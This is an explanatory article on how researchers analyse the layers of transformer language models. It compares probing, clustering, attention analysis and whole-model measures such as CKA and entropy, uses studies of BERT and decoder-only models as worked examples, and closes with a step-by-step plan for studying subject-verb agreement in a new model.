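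Probes could test what the critical layers compute. Li and Subramani (2025) ran layer sweeps for eight linguistic tasks on 25 models, including Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, in *Echoes of BERT*. They found syntax in the early layers, meaning and information about entities in the middle ones, and discourse, or how sentences fit together, in the later ones. Probes like these can identify specific properties, which the NMI curve can't. For mathematics, a researcher could train a regression probe on the hidden state at each equals sign to predict the result of the calculation. If the result became decodable at Qwen's layer 23, and removing that layer made it undecodable in later layers, layer 23 would probably be doing arithmetic.

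Attention analysis could show where the model gets the numbers it calculates with. At Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, where removing attention does damage, a researcher could average each head's attention weight from the equals sign to the two numbers in the calculation, over thousands of problems. Patching the heads with high averages would then test whether the answer depends on them. At Llama's layer 18, even a clear attention pattern would not explain the layer's importance well, because removing attention there does little damage.

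Repeating the clustering would be the easiest improvement. With 50 sets of 14 problems and several random starts, the researchers could plot a range for each layer instead of a single line. They could also run the prompts through a Qwen model with random weights. *Part 1*, the opening post of a LessWrong series on token clusters, compared trained and random weights in GPT-2, BERT and the related model ALBERT, using many prompts. Tokens formed clusters even with random weights, and the trained weights slowed the process down. If the NMI curve of an untrained Qwen also fell in layers 20 to 25, the fall couldn't be evidence of anything the model had learned about mathematics.

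## Measuring change across the model without clusters

An NMI curve depends on the number of clusters and where the clustering algorithm starts. Other measures summarize a whole model without sorting its hidden states into groups. Some compare two layers, so researchers can plot every layer against a fixed reference or show the scores for all pairs in a grid. Others score each layer separately.

| Measure | What it measures | What it ignores | What researchers choose |
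|---|---|---|---|
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Whether two layers agree on which tokens are similar | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | Tokens, type of similarity |
| Canonical correlation | Whether weighted sums of entries at two layers correlate | Any reversible linear change | Directions to keep, how to average |
| Representational similarity analysis | Whether two layers agree on which texts are far apart | Depends on the distance measure | Distance measure, how to turn a text into one vector |
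| Entropy | How evenly one layer's hidden states spread over directions | Rotation, uniform scaling | One prompt or many, whether to equalize vector lengths |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many directions hidden states vary in locally | Rotation, uniform scaling | Estimator, size of a neighbourhood |

### CKA and the outlier problem

To calculate CKA, a researcher subtracts the average hidden state at a layer from every token's hidden state, then takes the dot product of every pair of tokens. This gives a table of similarities with one row and one column per token. CKA measures how closely the tables from two layers match. The hidden states can have different numbers of entries, so the layers can even come from different models. If X and Y hold the centred hidden states, with one row per token, linear CKA is

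$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes that rotating a layer or multiplying it by a constant leaves the score unchanged. Other versions replace the dot product with a similarity that emphasizes close neighbours. In tests on image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found such a version slightly less stable than linear CKA, even with three times as many images.

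A single token can dominate the CKA score. Suppose each hidden state has one entry, and four tokens have the values −1, −1, 1 and 1 at one layer and −1, 1, −1 and 1 at another. The products of the paired values are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which add up to 0, so CKA is 0. Now add a fifth token with a value of 20 at both layers. Subtracting the new average, 4, gives (−5, −5, −3, −3, 16) and (−5, −3, −5, −3, 16). CKA is now 320²/(324 × 324), or 0.98, although the first four tokens' values at the two layers are still uncorrelated.

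Standardizing each entry doesn't help, because the problem comes from one token rather than one entry. Leaving out the fifth token returns the score to 0, and scaling every token's vector to the same length reduces it to 0.03.

Real models contain tokens like this. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters and found that the hidden state of the start marker grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. A CKA grid that includes this token could show a large block of nearly identical middle layers mainly because one enormous vector barely changes between them.

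CKA is also too high when there are few tokens. For two layers of unrelated random numbers, with N tokens and P entries per hidden state, the expected score is about P/(P + N). With 4,096 entries, the score is about 0.98 for 100 tokens and 0.29 for 10,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a corrected version, whose scores can range from −1 to 1.

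### Canonical correlation and representational similarity

Canonical correlation analysis compares two layers by finding a weighted sum of each layer's entries such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across tokens. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) that any reversible linear change to a layer's entries leaves the result the same, even if it stretches some directions more than others.

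Such stretching does change CKA. Suppose four tokens have the hidden states (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), and a later layer multiplies the first entry by 10. The canonical correlation between the layers is 1, but CKA is 0.71. A linear probe could recover the same information from both layers, while k-means would group the later layer's tokens almost entirely by their first entry. Canonical correlation is therefore closer to measuring what a probe can recover, while CKA is closer to measuring what clustering detects. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating entries in a layer's hidden states can also push CKA towards 0, although the copies add no information.

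Canonical correlation fails when hidden states have more entries than there are tokens, because some weighted sum of the entries can then match almost anything. The usual remedy, SVCCA, first reduces each layer to the directions that account for 99% of its variance. Another variant, PWCCA, gives more weight to the sums that represent more of the layer.

Representational similarity analysis came from neuroscience, where researchers used it to compare brain activity with computer models. Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues applied it to three sizes of Llama in *Evolution of LLM Stages*. They ran a set of sentences through each model, averaged each sentence's hidden states at every layer, and calculated how dissimilar the averages were for each pair of sentences. They then compared the layers' lists of dissimilarities.

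Suppose three pairs of sentences have dissimilarities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 at one layer and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at another. Both layers put the pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, even though the most dissimilar pair is much closer together at the second layer. The distance measure also determines what the analysis ignores. For example, rotating the hidden states leaves their cosine similarities unchanged but can change the correlations between their entries.

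Gandikota and colleagues found that early layers resembled each other, middle layers varied more, and late layers converged again. Averaging over tokens needs care, because if the average includes a start marker whose vector is 1,000 times as long as the others, every sentence will have nearly the same average.

### Entropy and dimension

Entropy and dimension describe one layer at a time. To calculate a layer's entropy, a researcher finds the direction that accounts for most of the hidden states' total squared length, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the rest, and so on. If p_j is the share along direction j, then

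$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

The participation ratio (PR) turns the same shares into an effective number of directions. Two equal shares give an entropy of 1 bit and a PR of 2. Shares of 99% and 1% give an entropy of 0.08 bits and a PR of 1.02. Researchers describe a layer with low values as compressed.

Intrinsic dimension instead measures how hidden states vary within a small neighbourhood. Points on a circle have a participation ratio of 2, because the circle spans two directions, but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because nearby points vary only along the curve. One way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to count neighbours. Doubling the radius of a small neighbourhood roughly doubles the number of points inside if they lie along a curve, and roughly quadruples that number if they lie on a surface.

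None of these numbers shows which directions a layer uses. Two layers can have the same entropy and dimension but arrange the tokens in completely different ways.

### Do the middle layers compress information?

Skean and colleagues tested whether the last layer gives the best representation of a text. They turned each layer's hidden states into embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole text, and used these for 32 tasks, such as classifying texts or ranking them by relevance. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average. The best layer was often near the middle.

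Skean and colleagues also measured the entropy of the hidden states within each prompt. It dipped sharply in Pythia's middle layers, and more deeply in larger models. Entropy stayed high in BERT and was fairly flat in Mamba. They suggest that training a model to predict the next token tends to make its middle layers discard unneeded detail.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a more specific cause, which is that the first token's vector grows much longer than the others. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. If the first vector grows to length 100 and the other 99 stay the same, the first accounts for 99% of the total squared length, and entropy falls to 0.14 bits.

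Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a sufficiently long vector must have this effect and then tested it on Llama 3 8B. They removed the first layer's MLP update to the start marker, which kept the marker's vector from growing so large. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The attention sinks disappeared too, so the large vector seems to cause both the sinks and the drop in entropy.

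One of Skean and colleagues' own results fits this explanation. They measured entropy at several points inside each layer and found only mild compression in the normalized inputs and in the outputs of attention and the MLP. The sharp drop appeared after the model added those outputs to the residual stream. Normalization gives every token's vector a similar length, so it would hide a drop caused by one very long vector.

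The middle layers still produced better embeddings, whatever caused the dip. But low entropy within a prompt isn't good evidence that a layer has discarded information about ordinary tokens. A researcher should at least repeat the measurement without the first token.

The choice of tokens can also reverse the result, because the same layers can look compressed within one prompt and expanded across many. Gandikota and colleagues found that Llama models began to use more dimensions at about 40% of their depth. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, note that earlier studies comparing tokens from different texts instead found that dimension peaked in the early to middle layers.

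### Phases and their names

Researchers often divide a curve or a grid of scores into phases. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three: the model mixes information between tokens in the first 20% of its layers, compresses it until about 85% of the way through, and refines its prediction in the rest. In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) also find three phases, which they call feature extraction, compression and specialization.

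For each layer, Fu and colleagues used 2,000 Wikipedia sequences to fit the matrix that best converts one set of hidden states into the next. They then calculated the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it transmits different directions, and counted those above a small fraction of the largest to get its effective rank. In GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 entries, the effective rank fell from 728 at layer 2 to 323 at layer 3 and rose to 756 by the last layer. It also fell and recovered in Llama 3.2 1B and a small distilled DeepSeek model, but stayed high throughout in RoBERTa, an encoder. A grid of CKA scores, which measure the similarity between layers' hidden states, showed three blocks of layers.

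The size of the dip depends heavily on the threshold. When Fu and colleagues varied the threshold, the effective rank at layer 3 ranged from 64 to 507, while the first two layers stayed near 764. One large singular value can also lower the rank. With a threshold of one tenth of the largest value, singular values of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 give a rank of 3. If the matrix also has a singular value of 20, the threshold rises to 2 and the rank falls to 1. When Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a nonlinear method, effective rank stayed high at every layer, so the middle layers no longer looked compressed.

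Fu and colleagues label GPT-2's layers 3 and 4 "syntax analysis" and the next two "semantic core", but they took these roles from earlier research. A matrix's singular values don't distinguish syntax from meaning, so checking the labels would take probes and interventions.

Haim and McNamee did use interventions. They gave 144 prompts such as "Four months from March is" to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and tried to change the answer in two ways. They altered the hidden state at the starting month by adding the average difference between that month and another, which worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. They also altered the hidden state at the last token by adding the average difference between prompts with two different predicted answers, which worked mainly in the final third.

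They conclude that the models switch from processing context to forming a prediction. The two interventions are much better evidence for this than a bend in a curve, but they act on different tokens. Once attention has copied the month to the last token, changing the original month should have little effect. Before that, the last token has no answer to change. The switch may therefore show when information about the month moves between tokens, and other information could move earlier or later.

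To see whether the geometry changed at the same depth, Haim and McNamee compared the distances between hidden states with the differences between the models' predictions on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. When the tokens varied from passage to passage, the angle between two hidden states began to track the difference in predictions only in the late layers, and ordinary distance had no stable relationship with it. When every passage ended in the same full stop, both measures tracked predictions increasingly well with depth, without a sudden switch.

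In a final pair of interventions, changing only the direction of the last token's hidden state altered the answer in the late layers, while changing only its length did not alter the answer at any layer. Linear CKA and ordinary k-means both depend on length, so in late layers they may show large changes that barely affect which token the model outputs.

### Changes that matter

The size of a change in the hidden states doesn't always match its importance. Suppose four tokens have the hidden states (−10, −1), (−10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 1), and the second entry shows whether the subject is plural. If a layer sets that entry to 0, CKA between the hidden states before and after is above 0.999, but a probe for plural subjects would fall to chance accuracy. Conversely, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise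 can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations. If later layers don't use the noisy directions, the output stays the same.

Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, tried to separate the important part of each layer's update from the rest. For a given token, Yoo found the 64 most similar hidden states at the same layer and fitted a linear map from those states to the corresponding ones at the next layer. Applying the map to the token's hidden state predicts its next one without using any other token in the text. The remainder is the map's prediction error. Yoo then replaced the real hidden states with the predicted ones, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much its output changed.

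In seven models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the predicted update pointed in almost the same direction as the real one. Larger prediction errors tended to accompany larger changes in the output, with average rank correlations from 0.32 in DistilGPT2 to 0.91 in the smallest Pythia model. Yoo concludes that the functionally important computation is concentrated in the part of the update that the prediction misses.

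The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because any large error in a hidden state is likely to disturb the output more than a small one. Adding random errors of the same size would show whether the remainder affects the output differently. The remainder also isn't simply the contribution of attention, because it depends on the kind of map, as Yoo acknowledges. A small neural network captured some of what the linear map missed. Where the linear map's errors were largest, their correlation with changes in the output was only 0.06, compared with 0.53 for the network's errors.

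Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) used CKA for a more direct test in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. They compared six base models with versions trained for reasoning. They recorded vectors at 11 points inside each layer, including the queries, keys and values, and calculated CKA between every pair of points in a model. They then reduced these scores to one coordinate per point, so that points with similar CKA scores had similar coordinates, and averaged the coordinates within each layer.

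The overall curves looked much the same before and after reasoning training, but in each pair a block of neighbouring layers had shifted more than the rest. The researchers copied the weights of that block from the reasoning model into a third version trained to follow instructions. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 mathematics problems used to find the blocks, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of competition problems. Copying blocks of the same width that didn't overlap with the chosen one lowered accuracy on average.

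The size of the shift was almost uncorrelated with how much a layer's weights had changed (median rank correlation −0.014), so a simple comparison of weights would have missed these blocks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the block ran from layer 15 to layer 22 and included the two layers whose removal most reduced mathematical performance in the ablations by Nepal and colleagues. A randomly placed block of that width would include both about 20% of the time, so the match is interesting but could be luck.

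Lee and colleagues' result shows that reasoning training stored something useful in these layers, but not what the layers compute or that they do all the reasoning. The choice of text affected the result here too. When they used two sets of competition problems to find the blocks, the new blocks overlapped the original ones in two of the six models for one set and in none for the other.

### Where summaries are most useful

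Whole-model summaries are good for comparing many models. They need no labels, one pass over the text provides the hidden states for every layer, and layer 10 of one model doesn't have to correspond to layer 10 of another. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) compares 31 models on the texts from 30 tasks. Doing this with probes designed for each task would be a large project. The paper uses three measures: how far the main directions of variation turn between layers, how many of a text's nearest neighbours stay the same, and how closely groups of neighbouring texts match those at the last layer.

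On average, the path of the main directions bent most sharply at 56% of the depth in encoder models built to produce embeddings, 89% in decoder models built for the same purpose, and 78% in ordinary language models. All three measures also helped predict which embedding models would perform well, without using any labels from the tasks.

Different measures can give different results for the same layers. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compared English texts with their Italian translations in DeepSeek-V3. Similarity was greatest in the central layers according to CKA and two other measures. But when the researchers joined the vectors of the last 20 tokens end to end, CKA was also very high in the first layers, while the other two measures were not. Joining the vectors multiplies the number of entries by 20, so CKA's bias towards high scores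 may be partly responsible.

Jiang and colleagues used their three measures to decide which layers to remove from a model. When they removed 15% or 20% of the layers, only the comparison with the last layer did better than choosing at random. The number of neighbours that stayed the same had helped to identify good models, but not layers that a model could do without.

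## The three methods applied to the same model

When two methods are applied to different models and give different answers, the difference may come from the models. BERT makes it easier to compare the methods themselves, because several teams studied it in 2019 using probing, hidden-state clustering and attention analysis.

### BERT in 2019

Many language systems of the time were pipelines in which one program labelled parts of speech, another worked out the grammar, and later ones dealt with meaning. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

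They trained probes for eight tasks and measured depth in two ways. In one, each probe read a weighted average of all the layers and learned the weights itself. In the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain in F1 score, Δ, from adding each layer. The expected layer is the average depth of these gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

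Gains of 6, 3 and 1 points at layers 1, 2 and 3 give (6 + 6 + 3)/10, or 1.5.

Tenney and colleagues found the pipeline's order in both measures: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). But in the 24-layer BERT, most gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They suggest that probes can guess many easy examples from shallow clues, so the early gains don't show where BERT resolves the hard ones.

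The order also broke down in individual sentences. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", Tenney and colleagues found that the probes identified Toronto as the target of "smoked" by layer 2 or 3. The probes' label for Toronto changed from a place to an organization, the sports team, only in layers 3 to 7.

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) used both clustering and probing on the 12-layer BERT. They clustered 3,000 phrases with known types, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, and 500 stretches of text that weren't phrases. At every layer, they combined the hidden states at the first and last tokens of each phrase or stretch into a single vector, sorted the vectors into ten clusters, and used NMI to compare the clusters with the phrase types. Their probes predicted ten properties of whole sentences from the hidden state at BERT's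 start marker. The table shows the clustering scores and the accuracy of four probes.

| Layer | Phrase types (NMI) | Sentence length | Sequence of main phrases | Swapped words | Swapped clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 93.9% | 63.6% | 50.3% | 53.9% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 96.2% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 59.3% |
| 5 | 0.24 | 92.0% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 64.1% |
| 7 | 0.19 | 83.7% | 84.1% | 83.0% | 74.8% |
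| 9 | 0.17 | 80.1% | 83.1% | 87.0% | 78.7% |
| 12 | 0.19 | 69.5% | 76.5% | 86.4% | 74.9% |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT has surface features in its bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. They also probed a BERT model with random weights. The random model did better than the trained one on sentence length at the last layer (90.9% against 69.5%) but far worse on the sequence of main phrases at layer 9 (43.3% against 83.1%), so training matters for the syntactic result.

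The depth also depended on how difficult the examples were. In another test, a probe predicted whether a verb was singular or plural. Its accuracy was already 90.9% at layer 1 when no misleading noun came between the subject and the verb. For sentences that had such a noun, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", accuracy was 40.4% at layer 1, worse than guessing, and peaked at 75.7% at layer 8.

Van Aken and colleagues studied BERT models fine-tuned to answer questions. They reduced each layer's hidden states for one question and its accompanying text to two dimensions, plotted them, and described four phases. Tokens first grouped by topic, and then names moved closer to related words. Next, the question's tokens moved closer to the facts needed to answer it, and finally the answer separated from the other tokens. In one puzzle, "Emily" was grouped with "wolf" in the middle layers, and the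 answer, "cats", was separate from the other tokens at the end.

Their probes broadly agreed. Accuracy peaked first for types of named entity, later for coreference and relations between entities, and in the last layers for the relevance of a sentence to the question. The plots are weaker evidence because they show selected examples. The researchers checked them with k-means but chose the number of clusters to match the groups they had already seen. One plot of layer 7 showed tokens grouped by the sentence they came from. Similar grouping by problem could explain the falling NMI curve for mathematics in Llama and Qwen.

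### Why clusters and probes gave different answers

In Jawahar and colleagues' study, the clusters matched phrase types best at layer 1, while the syntactic probes did best in the middle layers. These results are compatible because k-means groups vectors mainly by their largest differences, while a linear probe can use any direction that separates the labels. For example, if differences in topic grow larger in later layers, the clusters will match phrase types less well, even though a probe could still identify them.

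The two experiments also used different vectors and tested different properties. The clusters used vectors for short phrases, while the probes read the start marker, which contains nothing about a particular sentence until attention brings it there. That alone would delay the probes' peak. The clusters were compared with phrase types, which are often predictable from the first word. A phrase that starts with "the" is usually a noun phrase and one that starts with "in" is usually a prepositional phrase, so the high NMI at layer 1 may reflect individual words more than grammar. Jawahar and colleagues could have tested this by reporting clustering scores for the embeddings or for the untrained model, but they didn't. They could also have trained a probe to predict the same phrase types from the same vectors. If its accuracy had stayed high while NMI fell, distance would have been the likely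 explanation.

### What the attention heads added

Jawahar and colleagues also built a grammatical tree from one attention head in layer 2 for the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The tree correctly linked "keys" to "are" and each "the" to its noun, but this was only one sentence, and the researchers supplied the root. Two studies of larger samples, by Clark and colleagues and by Htut and colleagues, found heads that matched particular grammatical relations well but none that covered grammar as a whole.

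Probes recovered more grammatical structure than single attention heads did. Jawahar and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and Manning, who consistently recovered whole parse trees from a linear transformation of the hidden states. One reason is that an attention pattern covers only one head's transfers in one layer, while a hidden state accumulates the results of every head and MLP up to that point. Another is that probes are trained on labelled sentences, whereas the tests of single heads only picked the best head for each relation. When Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the attention weights of all the heads, it found many more grammatical links than any one head did.

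### Doubts about the order

The evidence for the popular idea that BERT's layers form a pipeline is weaker than it first looked. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) probed a Dutch and a multilingual BERT and found that even the information for one task, labelling parts of speech, was spread over different layers.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) reanalysed the 2019 results in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* They ranked Jawahar and colleagues' tasks from surface to syntactic to semantic and compared this ranking with each task's best layer. The rank correlation was 0.596, but it fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks. All three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peaked between layers 6 and 9. Some of the semantic labels were also doubtful, since verb tense and subject number are arguably matters of grammar.

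In Tenney and colleagues' results, the expected layer correlated strongly with the pipeline's order (0.933), but the average depth of the learned weights didn't (0.319). The expected layer can also be misleading. If two tasks each gain 10 points at layer 2, and the second also gains one point at each of layers 3 to 12, their expected layers are 2 and 4.75. The second task looks deeper, although its largest gain comes at the same layer as the first's. Niu and colleagues point out that gains for the semantic tasks were spread over many layers in this way.

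They then built a probe that learned, for each sentence, how much weight to give every layer and token. Across 20 random seeds, the correlation with the pipeline's order was 0.503 for all tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The layer with the most weight varied between sentences and seeds, while the token with the most weight was usually stable, such as the verb for tense. The residual stream can make the same information available at many layers, and the probe may give weight to any of them, so the learned weights don't directly measure where information is. This is also a reason not to assign a property to one layer.

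Surface features do seem to be easiest to read from BERT's early layers. The claim that syntax comes before meaning has less support in BERT, though results from decoder-only models are more favourable. Li and Subramani found that order in their 25 models, and *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) partially confirmed it with geometric methods.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on syntax in transformers. Among 56 probing studies that reported a location, the strongest results came most often from the middle layers, though researchers usually described syntax as stronger there, not as confined to those layers. Only 19% of the papers used interventions, and 58% of the results came from BERT and its variants. The review therefore gives good evidence about where probes succeed, mainly in the BERT family, but much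 less evidence about what information those models use.

### Four stages in decoder-only models

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues combined several methods to study decoder-only models from five families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. Changing the first layer ruined every model, and changes near the end could also do serious damage. The middle layers were much more robust, and swapping two of them usually did less harm than deleting one. CKA grids showed blocks of similar layers. From this and other evidence, Lad and colleagues proposed four overlapping stages with no exact boundaries.

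The first proposed stage is detokenization, in which early layers join the pieces of a word or name. Attention heads in these layers attended more to nearby tokens than later heads did. In Pythia 2.8B, one early head behaved differently when the last four tokens of a text formed a single word. The damage from deleting the first layer is consistent with detokenization but doesn't establish it, because early layers also do other things that later layers depend on, such as lengthening the start marker's vector.

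Feature engineering, in which layers build up information about meaning, rests mainly on probes. Lad and colleagues trained them to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, but it stayed below 65%, where guessing would give 50%. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix, W_U, to an earlier hidden state:

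$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

The result is a prediction of the next token from layer ℓ. This prediction was very uncertain in the early and middle layers, so the information that the probes found there had not yet produced a clear prediction. However, the logit lens can miss a prediction that is present in a form the output matrix doesn't decode well. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found this in transformers for tabular data, where separate decoders for each layer stopped improving at an earlier layer than the model's original decoder did.

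Around the midpoint, the logit lens predictions began to approach the model's final prediction. Lad and colleagues call this stage prediction ensembling. They searched the MLPs for prediction neurons, which strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and suppression neurons, which strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint and peaked at about 85% of the depth. In GPT-2 XL, probes that combined several such neurons predicted whether the next token ended in "-ing" better than probes on single neurons. This is weak evidence that the model itself combines them, because combining several imperfect predictors often improves accuracy even if the model doesn't do so.

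The last stage, residual sharpening, removes unlikely tokens from the prediction. Suppression neurons became more common near the end of the model, and the MLPs' updates grew larger. The researchers also ran blocks of five layers twice. Predictions became more certain when the repeated block came from the second half of the model, and benchmark scores improved when it came from 80–90% of the depth. These results support the idea that late layers sharpen predictions, but they don't show that suppression neurons cause the sharpening, because the repeated blocks also contain prediction neurons and attention heads.

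### What later work supports

Detokenization now has the best support. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that are normally one token into two pieces and compared the hidden state at the second piece, near the end of the model, with the one for the whole word. In Llama 2 7B, "po" + "or" gave a cosine similarity of 0.91 with "poor", but "err" + "or" gave only 0.48 with "error".

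Both pairs end in the same token, so the difference must come through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at that token from successful runs into failed ones. At the model's second layer, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and the successful run's word. When the two words shared their first token instead, as in "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap and copying the MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the earlier token, and the MLP combines that information with the last token.

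The same division of labour appeared in twelve models from eight families, within the first 6–30% of the layers. In Llama 2, nearly all of attention's effect came from the value vectors. Copying the attention patterns alone changed almost nothing, so a study of only the patterns would have missed the source of this effect. The experiments cover only words that the tokenizer can also represent as a single token, and names or rare words might work differently.

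Support for the other boundaries is more mixed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe three phases, also with mixing early and refinement late, but they divide the middle differently. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that Llama models can also mix tokens heavily in their middle layers. But *ShishuLM* (2025) cites work by Csordás and colleagues in which layers at similar relative depths matched best across models of different sizes, as we would expect if the stages were general.

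The stages may also depend on the task. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a different sequence for mathematics problems: recognizing the type of problem, planning the operation, attaching the numbers to it and computing the answer. The sequence appeared in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, though in Gemma and Qwen the final answer became decodable only towards the last layer. These steps could take place within Lad and colleagues' broader stages, so the two accounts may not conflict.

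How robust the middle layers appear also depends on the test. The models Lad and colleagues tested kept 72–95% of their original top predictions on ordinary text, but removing one critical layer from Llama or Qwen badly damaged performance in mathematics, perhaps partly because small errors add up in long answers. In the published abstract, Lad and colleagues call the four stages a hypothesis, a label that still seems right for all but the first stage.

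### A plan for a new model

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a new decoder-only model, with 40 layers of 32 heads each, chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The three methods can narrow down which layers and heads to test before the researcher runs any compute-intensive interventions.

1. Build 1,000 pairs of phrases that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and vary the last noun independently. Check that the model usually prefers the right verb.
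2. Store the hidden state at the last noun after every layer, and use CKA to compare each layer with the next. Use the version corrected for small samples. Repeat this with other phrases and with an untrained copy of the model. Suppose the trained model changes most between layers 13 and 18.
3. Cluster the hidden states in those six layers and read the groups. Average each head's attention weight from the last noun to the subject, which means examining 192 heads instead of 1,280. Suppose the phrases start to regroup by the subject's number at layer 15, where two heads attend strongly to the subject. The hypothesis is that these heads copy the number to the last noun.
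4. Write down what this predicts: a probe for the subject's number should improve sharply at layer 15. Then probe all 40 layers, using new nouns in the test set and a control with random labels. Report phrases with a misleading last noun separately.
5. Ablate the two heads, separately and together, and compare the damage with that from random heads in the same layer. Then patch their outputs from singular phrases into plural ones and check whether the model switches from "are" to "is". An unrelated task will show whether the damage is general.

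The results may not agree, and each disagreement suggests a different explanation.

| Disagreement | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The probe improves where CKA shows little change | The number takes up a small part of the hidden state | Ablate that layer even though it isn't on the shortlist |
| CKA shows a large change but the probe doesn't improve | The layer changes something else, or only the length of the vectors | Scale the vectors to equal length and read the clusters |
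| The probe succeeds but the clusters ignore number | Other properties dominate the distances | Standardize the entries and cluster again |
| The clusters match number but the probe fails on new nouns | The clusters follow particular words | Cluster phrases with the new nouns |
| A head attends to the subject but the probe doesn't improve | The head carries something else or very little, or the number was already there | Measure the vector it adds and probe the layer before |
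| The probe improves but no head attends to the subject | The number came through another token, or through many small weights | Probe the tokens in between |
| The probe succeeds but ablation has no effect | The model doesn't use the information, or has a backup | Ablate several heads together |
| Ablation changes the verb but the probe fails | The number is in a nonlinear form or at another token, or the damage is general | Try a stronger probe, other tokens and the unrelated task |

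The shortlist is the riskiest part of this plan, because an important layer may barely change the hidden states and so be left off it. Once the researcher has stored the hidden states, probing every layer takes little extra work. It's also worth ablating a few layers that neither CKA nor the probe picked out. If ablating one of them changes the verb as much as ablating layer 15 does, the shortlist missed an important layer.
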